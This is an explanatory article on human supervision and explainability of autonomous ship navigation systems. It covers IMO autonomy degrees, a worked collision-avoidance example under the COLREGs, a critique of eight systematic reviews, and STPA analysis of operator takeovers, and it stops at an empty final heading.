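# Human-AI interaction and explainability in maritime autonomous ships: what systematic reviews find

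## Autonomous ships and the people who supervise them

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate, to a varying degree, without human intervention. Its software does some of the work that a crew does on an ordinary ship, such as detecting traffic, judging the risk of collision, choosing a course and steering. People supervise that software, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. Some are bridge officers, navigators who keep watch on board and are responsible for the ship's movements during that watch. Others are remote operators, who supervise or steer ships from a remote operation centre, usually ashore. Research on human-AI interaction in shipping studies how well people can do this job, while research on explainability studies how a system can give them reasons for its behaviour that they can understand and use.

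The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the safety rules for international trade by sea. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which IMO (2026) introduced on a voluntary basis from 1 July 2026, counts a ship as a MASS only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that supports or replaces the crew in functions they would otherwise perform on board. Extra automation alone is not enough. This distinction is hard to apply because an ordinary autopilot, which holds a set heading, already does a helmsman's job. Crossley's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* describes the same difficulty for owners of conventional ships, who now face declarations that ask for a vessel's "degree of autonomy" and cause uncertainty when the ship has almost none.

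### The four degrees of autonomy

The phrase comes from a review of IMO's own treaties, the regulatory scoping exercise, which the organisation finished in 2021. For that exercise IMO sorted ships into four degrees:

- **Degree one:** seafarers on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, but the seafarers stay ready to take control.
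- **Degree two:** people at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
- **Degree three:** people at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

*Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship, fits degree one. It carries fertiliser from a factory at Herøya in southern Norway to the port of Brevik, a trip of about an hour. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara (2024), reported that by April 2024 the ship could leave the quay, make the crossing and dock by itself while a navigator on board oversaw the voyage. The crew still moored it by hand.

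The engine room provides a partial example of degree two. In 2024 Kongsberg, the Norwegian technology supplier, obtained approval in principle to move the chief engineer of *Yara Birkeland* and two other ships ashore, with other crew still aboard. Operators near Paris also took remote control of *VN Rebel*, an 80-metre merchant ship at Toulon, in a trial that France reported to IMO.

One degree-three vessel, a 24-metre survey craft, is in commercial work. In October 2025 the Norwegian authorities permitted it to operate entirely by remote control, without a support vessel nearby, according to its owner's announcement, *Reach Remote 1* (Reach Subsea, 2025).

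None of these ships is a comparable example of degree four. Yara calls the *Yara Birkeland*'s March 2023 voyage fully autonomous, but humans supervised it.

Each degree describes a whole ship, but a ship's functions can fall under different degrees. If the engineer works ashore while the navigator is on the bridge, the ship's engineering is at degree two and its navigation at degree one. IMO's Code uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees, which it does not define. For each function, the owner states whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, who supervises it and where that person is.

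### Ships in service and their crews

The number of autonomous ships worldwide depends on where one draws the line between automation and autonomy. Five ships of Norwegian companies are among the best documented, and they show how far crews have been reduced. Two are survey vessels with nobody on board. Kongsberg reports that *Reach Remote 2* joined its sister vessel in service in December 2025 and has since completed a 26-day remote operation off Australia.

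The other three are cargo ships, and they still have people aboard. *Yara Birkeland* began with a crew of five. In 2024 Kongsberg put the number at three, soon to fall to two. Yara cited regulation as the reason for keeping a crew, and expected the ship's autonomy trial, originally due to end in 2024, to be nearly complete by early 2026. The remaining two, *Marit* and *Therese*, are electric barges run by the grocery company ASKO. *Marit* is built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in mid-2026 it had two people aboard while it awaited final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

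Krogness also reports that three ships now sail without a chief engineer on board, and that one engineer ashore oversees all three. She does not name them, but they are probably *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*, the ships in the 2024 approval. The next step is permission to move the navigator ashore, and after that the captain. If the inference is right, *Yara Birkeland* still had both on board four years after it entered service. (Passenger craft are at an earlier stage; researchers in Trondheim have tried out a small ferry, *milliAmpere2*.)

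The remote operation centre for the three cargo ships is in Horten, on the Oslofjord. Staff there monitor the ships, send out engineers when something breaks and, if necessary, take over and steer. DNV, a classification society (a body that checks ships against technical standards), describes the ship, the centre, the digital link between them and the people at both ends as parts of one operating system. A remote operator can lose sight of the traffic if a camera or the link fails, whereas an officer on the bridge doesn't need the link to see it.

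The commercial argument for autonomous ships depends on one crew looking after several ships. Remote control alone moves the work ashore, which saves less on a cargo ship than on a small survey vessel. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean, whom Krogness interviewed, wants ships to become independent enough for a single crew to oversee a fleet. In normal operation, the crew would see only the most critical information from each ship. If one ship had a problem, the system would alert the crew and fill the screens with a full view of that ship. If several ships had problems at once, another crew would take over some of them. A project called SEAMLESS demonstrated this kind of fleet management in the Oslofjord in May 2026. The account comes from people who developed the system, and a demonstration cannot establish how often an operator would understand an unfamiliar situation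 in time. Kei (2026), vice president for technology at ABS, another classification society, writes in *MASS Momentum* that one current gap in the field is too little attention to how people will supervise and intervene.

### What the officer sees and what the machine does

A bridge officer judges traffic by eye and with three main instruments. Radar plotting tracks other ships' echoes and calculates their courses and speeds. The electronic chart shows the ship's own position among depths, coastlines and hazards. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives other ships' radio broadcasts of their identity, position, course and speed.

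An autonomous navigation system divides the work into three layers:

1. **Navigation** estimates where the ship is, how it is moving and what is around it. The word is narrower here than in a sailor's use. The layer combines satellite positions with radar, AIS and often cameras.
2. **Guidance** decides where the ship should go. In empty water it follows the planned route, and when another ship is in the way it works out a detour.
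3. **Control** turns the chosen course and speed into orders to the rudder and propeller, and corrects for wind and current.

A collision avoidance system is software that assesses the risk from nearby ships and proposes or carries out a manoeuvre. It is part of the guidance layer, but it can only take account of ships that the navigation layer has detected. Errors in one layer can therefore affect the next. If the navigation layer misses a fishing boat, the guidance layer plans a course through it, and the control layer may follow that course without error.

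### A crossing encounter

To judge the risk from another ship, officers and software both use the closest point of approach (CPA), the point at which two ships will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. The time until then is the TCPA. Let **r** be the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and **v** its relative velocity, which is the other ship's velocity minus one's own. After a time t the relative position is **r** + **v**t, and the square of the distance is

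|**r**|² + 2t(**r·v**) + t²|**v**|².

This is smallest where its rate of change is zero, which gives

TCPA = −(**r·v**) / |**v**|²

distance at CPA = |**r** + **v** · TCPA|.

A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed their closest point.

Suppose own ship (the navigator's term for the ship one is on) steers north at 12 knots, or 12 nautical miles an hour. Another ship is 4 nautical miles to the east and 5 to the north, and steers west at 12 knots. Both run on engines, the water is open and the visibility is good. With east and north as the two axes, the relative position is **r** = (4, 5) and the relative velocity is **v** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then **r·v** = −108 and |**v**|² = 288, so TCPA is 0.375 hours, or 22.5 minutes. The relative position is then (−0.5, 0.5), so the ships are about 0.71 nautical miles, or 1.3 kilometres, apart. The other ship crosses ahead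 of own ship two and a half minutes before that, one nautical mile off the bow.

If nobody acts, the ships miss each other, but the margin is less safe than it looks because the calculation depends on the measured speeds. If the other ship is actually making 11 knots, the closest approach shrinks to 0.43 miles. At 10 knots it is 0.13 miles (about 240 metres), roughly the length of a large ship.

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) specify who must act. Under Rule 7, the officer must assume a risk of collision when in doubt, or when the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not change appreciably. Here the bearing changes slowly, from 039° to 034° in the first ten minutes, while the distance falls from 6.4 miles to 3.6. A prudent officer would probably assume a risk of collision.

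In that case own ship must give way, because Rule 15 gives that duty to the ship that has the other on her starboard (right-hand) side. She must also avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if circumstances allow. Under Rule 17 the other ship must at first keep her course and speed. She may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that own ship is not acting properly, and she must do so when own ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. These duties apply only while the ships are in sight of one another. In fog, when the ships detect each other only by radar, neither has the right to keep her course and speed.

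How own ship should give way is less settled. The table shows the effect of several turns, assuming for simplicity that the ship turns instantly and loses no speed.

| Action of own ship | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Who crosses ahead |
|---|---:|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.71 | Other ship |
| Turns 10° to starboard at once | 1.26 | Other ship |
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 2.33 | Other ship |
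| Turns 30° to starboard after 10 minutes | 1.60 | Other ship |
| Turns 30° to starboard after 15 minutes | 1.23 | Other ship |
| Turns 30° to port at once | 0.96 | Own ship |

Distance alone would be a poor basis for the choice. The turn to port gives more room than holding course, but it takes own ship across the other's bow, which ships should avoid under Rule 15. An early 10° turn gives slightly more distance than a 30° turn after 15 minutes. But under Rule 8, changes should be large enough for the other ship's officer to notice readily, and that officer might well overlook a 10° turn and conclude that own ship was doing nothing.

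The COLREGs give no numerical thresholds for when a ship must act to avoid a collision or how far from the other ship it must pass. Rule 8 calls for action in ample time, with due regard to "good seamanship", and for passing at a safe distance. Rule 2 adds that following the rules does not excuse neglecting ordinary seamanlike precautions, and it permits departing from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A master may want a mile or more in open water and accept much less in a crowded strait. A third ship, or shallow water to starboard, could rule out the obvious turn. A programmer has to convert phrases such as "ample time" and "safe distance" into thresholds and weights, and an experienced officer may reasonably disagree with the result.

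Suppose the autonomous navigation system now has control, and a person is supervising from the bridge or a remote operation centre. After ten minutes, the ship is still heading north. The system may have accepted 0.71 miles as enough distance, or it may have a turn planned for two minutes from now. It may also have failed to detect the other ship, in which case the person has 12.5 minutes until the closest approach and rather less time to take over and manoeuvre well. The ship's movement is the same in all three cases, so the person needs information from the system to tell them apart in time.

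## The systematic reviews: what each one searched, counted and left out

A systematic review is a literature review whose authors state how they searched, which studies they included and how many they excluded. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a checklist and flow diagram for reporting such a review so that readers can follow and repeat the selection.

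At least eight reviews since 2022 have gathered research on the people who monitor autonomous ships. Two are broad. In *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems*, Veitch and Alsos (2022) asked how people control these ships, how researchers address the safety problems and what the obstacles are. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) covered situation awareness, collision avoidance and trust in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*. Two more reviews focus on seafarers' work. Li and Yuen (2024) examined how automation affects seafarers in *A human-centred review on maritime autonomous surfaces ships*. Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues (2025) examined how each new technology changes seafarers' role in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

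The other four are about decisions and design. *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* (Lynch and colleagues, 2022) covers teams of people and machines. A 2024 review examined how collision avoidance systems can make their decisions transparent. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) covered the same subject on a larger scale in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which they posted in September 2025 and have since revised. In the conference paper *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for principles that could help the move from ship to shore.

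| Review | Question | Search period | Databases | Screened and included | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and Alsos | How do people supervise and control autonomous ships? | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | 42 included | By three research questions |
| Lynch and colleagues | What shapes decisions in human-machine teams? | Until November 2020 | Google Scholar, ResearchGate, Scopus, Web of Science | 932 cut to 47, plus 18 | Thematic analysis, seven themes |
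| Li and Yuen | How do autonomous ships affect seafarers? | Until September 2023 | Scopus | 3,628 cut to 101 (abstract) or 113 plus 10 reports (method) | Themes drawn from the content |
| Decision transparency review, 2024 | How can collision avoidance decisions be made transparent? | January 2012 to September 2023 | Scopus, Web of Science, EBSCO | 111 cut to 22 | Thematic analysis, three groups |
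| Song and colleagues | What makes human-ship interaction safe and efficient? | Until May 2024 | Scopus, Web of Science | 209 records; 105 included, 12 of them found through citations | By four research questions, with keyword maps |
| Xiang and colleagues | How does technology change the operator's role? | 2012 to February 2025 | Scopus, Web of Science | 143 cut to 81 | Keyword and author maps, content analysis |
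| Saghafian and colleagues | Which design principles support remote operation? | 2013 to 2025 | Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions, Compendex, IEEE | 26 full texts cut to 8 | By level: individual, team, organisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | How can transparency make autonomous ships safer to supervise? | 2015 to March 2025 | Web of Science, Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Dimensions | 213 cut to 100 | Narrative, with keyword maps and a proposed framework |

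Veitch and Alsos report three main findings. The first is that human operators actively help keep an autonomous ship safe and do more than stand by as a backup. The second is that researchers who take a risk-based approach to design most often use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback across the whole system of people and machines, and Bayesian networks, which link possible causes of an accident by their probabilities. The third is that operators ashore will need new skills and training. The second finding describes how researchers work, and the third is a forecast about a job that few people yet had.

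### Why the counts run from 8 to more than 100

Saghafian and colleagues kept so few papers because each had to report empirical research, apply principles of human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) or human-centred design, and concern shipping. Eighteen of the 26 papers they read in full failed to meet at least one of these criteria.

Zhang and colleagues set much looser criteria. A paper had to deal with autonomous or remotely operated vessels and with at least one topic from a list that included trust, interfaces, safety validation and governance. After removing 98 duplicates, they had 115 papers, of which they excluded 15. They accepted literature reviews, which make up 26 of the remaining 100. Papers about machines alone could qualify too, since engineers also use "situation awareness" for what a ship's sensors pick up. The 100 include a paper on where a group of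 unmanned craft should place their sonars and another on satellite links in the Arctic. Judging by the method labels in the appendix, roughly a dozen of the 100 put people in front of a simulator or a prototype, which is much closer to eight than the totals suggest.

The reviews also differ in how narrowly they searched. Li and Yuen used general words such as "automation", "ship" and "human", got 3,628 records and kept about one in thirty. Xiang and colleagues required each record to contain a term for autonomous ships, a term for technical development and a phrase such as "human machine", and got only 143 records. After filtering these by language, year and document type, they rejected just 12 for their content. A narrow search leaves fewer records to screen, but it misses papers that use other terms.

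Song and colleagues ran four searches, one for each of their questions, so the 105 studies they included come from several areas of research. Many of the studies are about algorithms for avoiding other ships. The search on trust returned the fewest records, 28 from Scopus and 16 from Web of Science.

Li and Yuen report 101 articles in their abstract, but 113 articles and ten reports from industry and public bodies in their method section. The journal received the paper in February 2023, seven months before the search date they give, so they may have repeated the search during revision and left the old figure in the abstract.

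The search dates also limit what the reviews cover. Lynch and colleagues published in December 2022 but finished searching in November 2020, before *Yara Birkeland* entered service. The searches by Xiang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues ended in early 2025, several months before the Norwegian permit for *Reach Remote 1*.

### No quality grades and no pooled effects

None of the eight reviews reports a pooled effect. Pooling, or meta-analysis, combines the results of several experiments into one estimate, such as how many seconds a certain display saves in a takeover. The experiments must measure the same outcome in comparable ways. The reviewers instead sorted papers into themes, which can show what researchers discuss but not how large a benefit is.

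Under the PRISMA checklist, authors should report how they assessed the risk of bias in each study. None of the seven reviews whose methods appear in the table names a tool for doing so. Li and Yuen say they controlled quality by searching Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work. Xiang and colleagues screened by hand for "relevance and quality" but give no criteria for quality. Lynch and colleagues had two people code passages from 16 of the 65 papers, and the two agreed 85% of the time. This agreement shows how consistently they sorted passages by theme, but not whether the papers' conclusions are sound.

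Zhang and colleagues come closest to grading the evidence. They distinguish concepts, simulator studies, tests with real hardware or human participants, field trials and monitoring of ships in operation, but they don't assign their 100 studies to these classes. An interface sketch therefore counts as much as a controlled experiment in their total. They say that evidence from ships in operation is still limited.

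Even the reviews' labels for study methods are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues and Saghafian and colleagues both include the same five studies, but they label the methods of three differently. One of the three is a 2022 study by Alsos and colleagues on how an autonomous ship can make its intentions clear to nearby vessels. Saghafian's group, which includes Alsos, classifies it as quantitative, while Zhang's group lists it as an interview study with experts. Readers will need to check the original papers to judge how strong the evidence is.

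### How far the reviews share their evidence

The reviews share fewer primary studies than their subjects suggest. The 2024 decision transparency review and the review by Zhang and colleagues cover nearly the same topic, and 21 of the 22 studies in the decision transparency review fall within Zhang and colleagues' search period. Yet only about seven of the 22 are among the 100 studies that Zhang and colleagues included. Their review omits a 2023 paper by van de Merwe and colleagues on automation transparency in maritime collision avoidance, although that topic is exactly what their review covers.

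This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that their 100 studies are representative. As evidence, they write that the literature on automation transparency shrinks to about a fiftieth when limited to autonomous ships. But a search can return few records either because little research exists or because its terms miss what exists, and the ratio is consistent with both.

Where the reviews overlap, one result can look like several. The decision transparency review and those of Zhang and of Saghafian and colleagues all include a 2018 study by Man and colleagues, in which people monitored six cargo ships from ashore. If all three reviews draw the same conclusion from it, that conclusion still rests on one study.

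Zhang and colleagues' 100 studies include five of the other seven reviews in the table, and a finding's origin can be lost when one review cites another. Lynch and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Wahlström and colleagues for the observation that people who operate uncrewed *aircraft* become bored with monitoring, and that handovers between them have led to accidents. Zhang and colleagues repeat the point, citing Lynch, but write only of "uncrewed operations" and place it under the loss of "ship sense" (the feel for a ship's motion and surroundings that a navigator has on board). Wahlström's paper is also among the 100 studies, so a reader could easily mistake an observation about aircraft for a finding about ships that has been confirmed three times.

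### Drones and aviation in Lynch and colleagues

Lynch and colleagues set out to learn from other industries, and they searched for papers on decision-making in human-machine teams in general. They state that they excluded papers on developing decision software and papers solely about interface design. Neither exclusion limits the review to ships, so their 65 papers are not all maritime studies, and they do not give a total for each industry in their account of the method. The discussion of decision support draws on collision alerts for pilots, military tactics, disaster response and control rooms. They tested their model of how the seven themes connect on the crash of an uncrewed aircraft, because they knew of no autonomous ship accident they could use.

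The comparison has some basis, since drone pilots and remote ship operators both work from screens and lack the physical cues they would have on board. Lynch and colleagues also note that aircraft move in three dimensions and are much faster than ships, so drone pilots have less time to decide. Evidence from drones is therefore better for identifying kinds of failure, such as an unnoticed alert, than for estimating how long a remote ship operator needs to decide.

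Lynch and colleagues left out papers that deal only with display design, which also matters because transparency is one of their seven themes.

### Errors in the review by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues assembled one of the broadest sets of studies in the table, and their appendix lists every study. Details in their text need to be checked before anyone relies on them.

In their most confusing slip, Zhang and colleagues mix up two modes of remote work. In remote supervision mode the operator monitors the ship and intervenes only when necessary, while in remote control mode (RCM) the operator steers it. A ship that needs no intervention should therefore stay in supervision mode, but they write that it "remains in RCM". They also compare the hazards of the two modes, drawing on an analysis by Cheng and colleagues (2023), which is the safer source for that comparison.

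Some dates in the review are wrong or inconsistent. It puts the 109th session of the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee in December 2025, but that session met in December 2024. It dates a model of situation awareness by Zhou and colleagues to 2018 in the text and 2019 in the reference list.

Other slips concern where the evidence comes from. Two works by Lynch and colleagues share one reference number, and the reference list gives only the literature review under it. Zhang and colleagues write that "participants" in this source named the variables and weightings behind a recommendation as critical to trust, but a literature review has no participants, so the reader cannot trace who they were. Zhang and colleagues also cite Chan and colleagues for the claim that a simple interface with diagnostic messages helps remote operators. The title of that study describes an experiment on how navigational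 officers recognise faults in *onboard* systems. The result may well hold ashore, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention that they are extending it.

### More about remote centres than about bridges

The 2024 decision transparency review reports surprisingly little attention to transparency on board. It says research seems to concentrate on remote operation centres, although collision-avoidance software should be at least as useful on a ship with a crew. The review presents this as an impression, without a tally. Its own 22 studies include several on decision support for ordinary sea-going ships, among them papers on NAVDEC, a system that shows the navigator a recommended manoeuvre and that its developers have tried out in the field.

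The way reviewers define their subject gives some support to the impression that the bridge is neglected. Lynch and colleagues concentrate on uncrewed ships (degree three). Xiang and colleagues concentrate on degrees two and three, although they write that degree one ships, where software advises a crew, are the ones already in use. Zhang's and Song's search terms require a phrase such as "autonomous ship" or "autonomous vessel". They would miss a study of how a bridge officer uses collision avoidance advice on a conventional ship if the study didn't use such a phrase. Some of the apparent neglect of the bridge may therefore come from the searches.

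The reviews don't fit today's fleet well. The three Norwegian cargo ships still have people on board, and results from remote centres may not apply to an officer who can look out of the window.

A second imbalance is between technology and people. Porathe, in *Autonomous ship research*, a set of slides, sorted 111 papers published between 2018 and July 2022 by subject. Collision avoidance accounted for 32 and motion control for 27. With sensors and cyber security added, 66 papers were technical. Another 38 dealt with law, risk, business or the environment, and only seven with human factors. Chinese and Norwegian institutions contributed most to the collection, with 33 entries each. In human factors, Norway had three entries and China none. (At least five of the eight systematic reviews admitted only publications in English, so work that Chinese researchers published in their own language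 is missing there.)

Porathe's count is not a systematic review. He started with a library search for "autonomous ships" and followed references from one paper to the next, so the result depends on where he began. He also gave each paper only one subject, so a risk analysis of operators' mistakes could be counted under risk instead of human factors. Veitch and Alsos, at the same university and in the same year, found 42 studies of human supervision and control. Porathe's proportions are therefore more useful than his count of seven human factors papers. More than half of the papers he collected were about avoiding collisions or controlling the ship's motion, and about 6% were about the people who work with these systems.

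## Human control: what operators do and how takeovers fail

Under direct control, a person gives every steering and engine order and the machine carries it out. Under supervisory control, the machine does the task while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. A backup operator only has to act when the machine fails or signals that it needs help.

In the crossing encounter, own ship heads north at 12 knots and should give way to a ship coming from starboard. An officer in direct control turns to starboard. A supervisor checks that the software has detected the other ship, finds out when the turn is due, and takes over if the turn seems too small or too late. An officer acting as a backup does nothing until an alarm sounds.

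Engineers often describe these positions in terms of a loop. Lynch and colleagues use "in the loop" for people who make decisions and enter commands, and "on the loop" for people who monitor an automated system. People monitoring the system who have lost track of what it is doing are "out of the loop", and they need time to catch up before they can take over safely. Lynch and colleagues see this risk on long, uneventful passages in open water, where people can get bored and stop checking actively. They also say that operators don't always know an automated system's limits, so they may not realise they should take over.

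### Safeguard or source of error

Veitch and Alsos find in *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* that operators have an active role in safety. This goes against a common argument for autonomous ships, that people are mainly a source of error. Software does not get tired or distracted, so on this view a ship becomes safer as people do less. Xiang and colleagues repeat the claim that autonomous shipping can reduce human error, but also write that the ships are far from independent of human supervision.

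The two views lead to different designs. An operator who serves as a backup can manage with a reliable alarm and a button for taking control. A supervisor expected to notice trouble before the software detects it needs to see what the software has detected and what it will do next, even when nothing is wrong.

Some researchers have described the operator both as a backup and as having a larger role. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) said that operators ashore would provide back-up control if the system failed. A year later, two of the three concluded that the job was larger than that. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) again describes the operator as a backup, and as the last safety barrier if the autonomous system fails.

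In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine technology designers and five navigators aboard two partially automated ferries, and observed the work on one of the ferries. The navigators also called themselves a "backup", by which they meant taking over from the automation ad hoc. The designers placed the navigators "in the loop" of a larger control system, but gave little weight to the skills and rules of thumb that navigators use on the spot, except in the most tightly controlled takeovers.

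To take over ad hoc, a navigator has to judge, often without a prompt, that the automation is not handling the situation. This is closer to the active role that Veitch and Alsos describe than to waiting for an alarm, so much of the dispute may come from people using "backup" for two different jobs. Five navigators are a small sample, but another study from the same group reports something similar. *From captain to button-presser* (Veitch, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) finds that on highly automated ferries, software carries out the navigation tasks and the operators manage the software, always "in the loop".

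### Where the 89–96% figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues write that human error accounts for an estimated 89–96% of collisions, citing two earlier papers. Other engineers who write about remote operation take this range from the reliability specialist B. S. Dhillon, along with a figure of 79% for groundings of towing vessels. Both figures also appear in *Human Error and Marine Safety*, a paper from around 2000 by Anita Rothblum of the US Coast Guard. Her collision figure came from accident studies of the early 1990s, so it describes conventional ships of that period.

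The older wording also says that human error *contributes to* 89–96% of collisions, while "accounts for" suggests that it is the whole cause. A collision that resulted from a misleading display, fog and a late turn would count towards the older figure, although better equipment might have prevented it.

Even with the right wording, the figure can't show that ships would be safer without people, because it leaves out the collisions that crews prevent. Suppose a fleet's equipment misses another ship 1,000 times a year, and officers notice in time 990 times. The other ten end in collisions, and investigators find a poor lookout in each. Human error then contributed to 100% of the collisions, even though people prevented 99% of the possible ones.

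The usual reply to the 89–96% argument is that automating a task changes the kind of error and where it occurs, since people still design, maintain and supervise the system. Lynch and colleagues cite work by Ahvenjärvi and by Hoem, who argue that many so-called human errors come from flaws in design, planning and procedures. Ramos, Utne and colleagues point out that uncrewed ships still need operators for supervision, remote control and unexpected situations. Lynch and colleagues also describe collisions between support vessels and offshore installations in the North Sea, where contributing factors included poor interfaces, failed communication and too little training in the automation.

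According to *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge*, automation also delays the consequences of an error and the chance to notice and correct it. The paper's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995. The ship's satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and switched to estimated positions, without any dramatic mistake by anyone on the bridge, and the autopilot followed those positions for more than a day.

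A designer therefore can't estimate an autonomous ship's collision risk by subtracting 89–96% from the collision rate of conventional ships. However, this evidence doesn't prove that an autonomous ship will have more accidents than a conventional one.

### Two operating modes and five scenarios

In remote supervision mode, the operator's main decision is whether to switch to remote control mode and steer. Cheng and colleagues point out that the software completes whole tasks by itself before the switch, and only carries out the operator's commands afterwards.

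Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of operator in supervision mode. One assesses the incoming information and decides whether to take control, while the other stays on standby until the system signals for a takeover. They call the first the "backup" operator, even though it is the more active role.

When something goes wrong, the work proceeds in a cycle:

1. The operator monitors the ship and responds to high-priority alarms.
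2. The system has a set period in which to recover and work out a solution.
3. If the system proposes a solution, the operator accepts or overrides it. If there is no proposal, the operator makes a plan.
4. The operator consults the group leader and carries out the chosen plan.
5. If the problem remains, the cycle starts again. Once it is over, the ship returns to supervision mode.

Every step uses some of the time before the closest approach. In the crossing encounter, an operator who first looks at the ship after ten minutes has 12.5 minutes for all the steps, including any wait for automatic recovery.

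Zhang and colleagues also list five scenarios that differ in who detects the hazard and who acts. The last column of the table applies them to the crossing encounter.

| Scenario | Who detects the hazard | Who chooses and carries out the manoeuvre | Crossing encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | System, after the operator approves its proposal | The software proposes a 30° turn to starboard and the operator accepts |
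| 2 | System | Operator, after rejecting the proposal | The software proposes 10°, which the other ship might not notice, and the operator turns 30° |
| 3 | System | Operator, because there is no proposal | Shallow water to starboard leaves the software without a solution, and the operator slows down |
| 4 | Operator only | Operator | The software misses the ship, but the operator sees it on a camera and turns |
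| 5 | Nobody | Nobody | Own ship holds her course, and only the other ship can still act |

In Scenario 1, the operator may approve a bad plan, even though this looks like the normal, safe case. Zhang and colleagues attribute this risk to feedback delay, confirmation bias and an incomplete picture of the situation. The scheme covers only systems that wait for approval, so a ship whose software turns unless someone objects fits none of the five scenarios.

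Scenario 4 is the strongest argument for an active supervisor. When the software misses a ship, nothing triggers an alarm, so an operator who waits for a request will miss the ship too, and scenario 4 becomes scenario 5.

### "Take control" as an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures before an accident happens. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that. An accident can happen without a broken part, for example when a correct command is given at the wrong moment. The method doesn't require a large record of past accidents, which autonomous ships don't have.

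In the third step, the analysts use a fixed set of prompts to identify unsafe control actions, as they are called in STPA. A command may be missing when it is needed, given when it isn't needed, given too early or too late, stopped too soon or continued too long, or have the wrong type or value. In remote supervision, the main command to examine is the switch to remote control.

In *A novel system-theoretic approach for human-system collaboration safety*, Cheng, Utne and colleagues (2023) combined STPA with a model of how operators think and applied the resulting method, STPA-Cog, to collisions and groundings in both operating modes. The model divides the work of an operator within a crew into taking in information, diagnosing the situation and deciding what to do, and acting. For each unsafe command, the analysts ask at which of these stages it could arise.

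The table shows both methods applied to "take control" in the crossing encounter. The analysis again assumes that the ship turns instantly and loses no speed. The first two columns come from STPA, and the third comes partly from the operator model.

| "Take control" is | Possible result | How the operator could get there |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software has missed the other ship. Own ship holds her course and passes at 0.71 miles, or at 0.13 if the other ship is really making 10 knots. | **Information:** the display doesn't show the ship. **Decision:** the operator sees the ship but assumes that the software will turn. **Crew:** two operators each think the other has taken over. |
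| Given needlessly | The software was about to turn 30° to starboard after 12 minutes, which would have given 1.45 miles. The operator takes over after ten minutes, turns 30° to port and passes at 0.23 miles. | **Information:** the display doesn't show the planned turn. **Decision:** the operator mistakes a later turn for no turn. **Action:** the operator enters the turn on the wrong side. |
| Given too late | The operator turns 30° to starboard after 20 minutes, with the other ship dead ahead and a mile away. The closest approach is 0.87 miles. | **Information:** the alarm comes late. **Decision:** the operator waits for the system to recover. **Action:** the transfer of control takes longer than expected. |

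In this example, the needless takeover is worse than doing nothing, because the turn to port takes own ship towards the other ship's path. Taking control is therefore not always the cautious choice.

Analysts can turn each unsafe command into a design requirement. Suppose the owner wants ships to pass at least a mile apart. A 30° turn to starboard achieves this until just after the 18th minute, but only until the 13th if the other ship is travelling at 10 knots. An alarm at 15 minutes would be too late in the second case, so the requirement for the alarm must allow for errors in the measured speed.

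STPA identifies what could go wrong, but not how often. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* combines STPA with a classification of human factors (HFACS) and applies the combined method to remotely controlled ships that still have seafarers on board. This broadens the search for causes, but still can't show how often they occur without data.

### What the 51% counts

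Zhang and colleagues report about 51% more "CSs" during decision-making in remote control mode than in remote supervision mode. They conclude that diagnosis and decisions demand more of the operator in remote control. They expand "CSs" as control scenarios, but the figure probably refers to causal scenarios, the ways an unsafe command could come about, because the abstract of the STPA-Cog paper they cite uses that term.

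The number of failure scenarios in such a list depends partly on how many commands the operator gives. A supervisor has one main command to get wrong, while a remote operator who is steering can omit, delay or misjudge any rudder or engine order. Remote control would therefore produce more scenarios even if each decision were easy.

The number of possible errors an analysis finds also depends on how finely the analysts divide the work. In a 2024 overview of earlier research, Cheng and colleagues mention one analysis that found 22 possible operator errors on autonomous ships and another that found 190. This difference doesn't mean that the operators in the second analysis were nearly nine times as likely to fail.

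The 51% therefore means that the analysts found more ways for an unsafe command to arise in remote control. It does not measure mental effort, which would require tests with people. It also doesn't show that supervision is safer, because one missing "take control" command can matter more than dozens of small steering errors that the operator notices and corrects.

### Takeovers in the simulator

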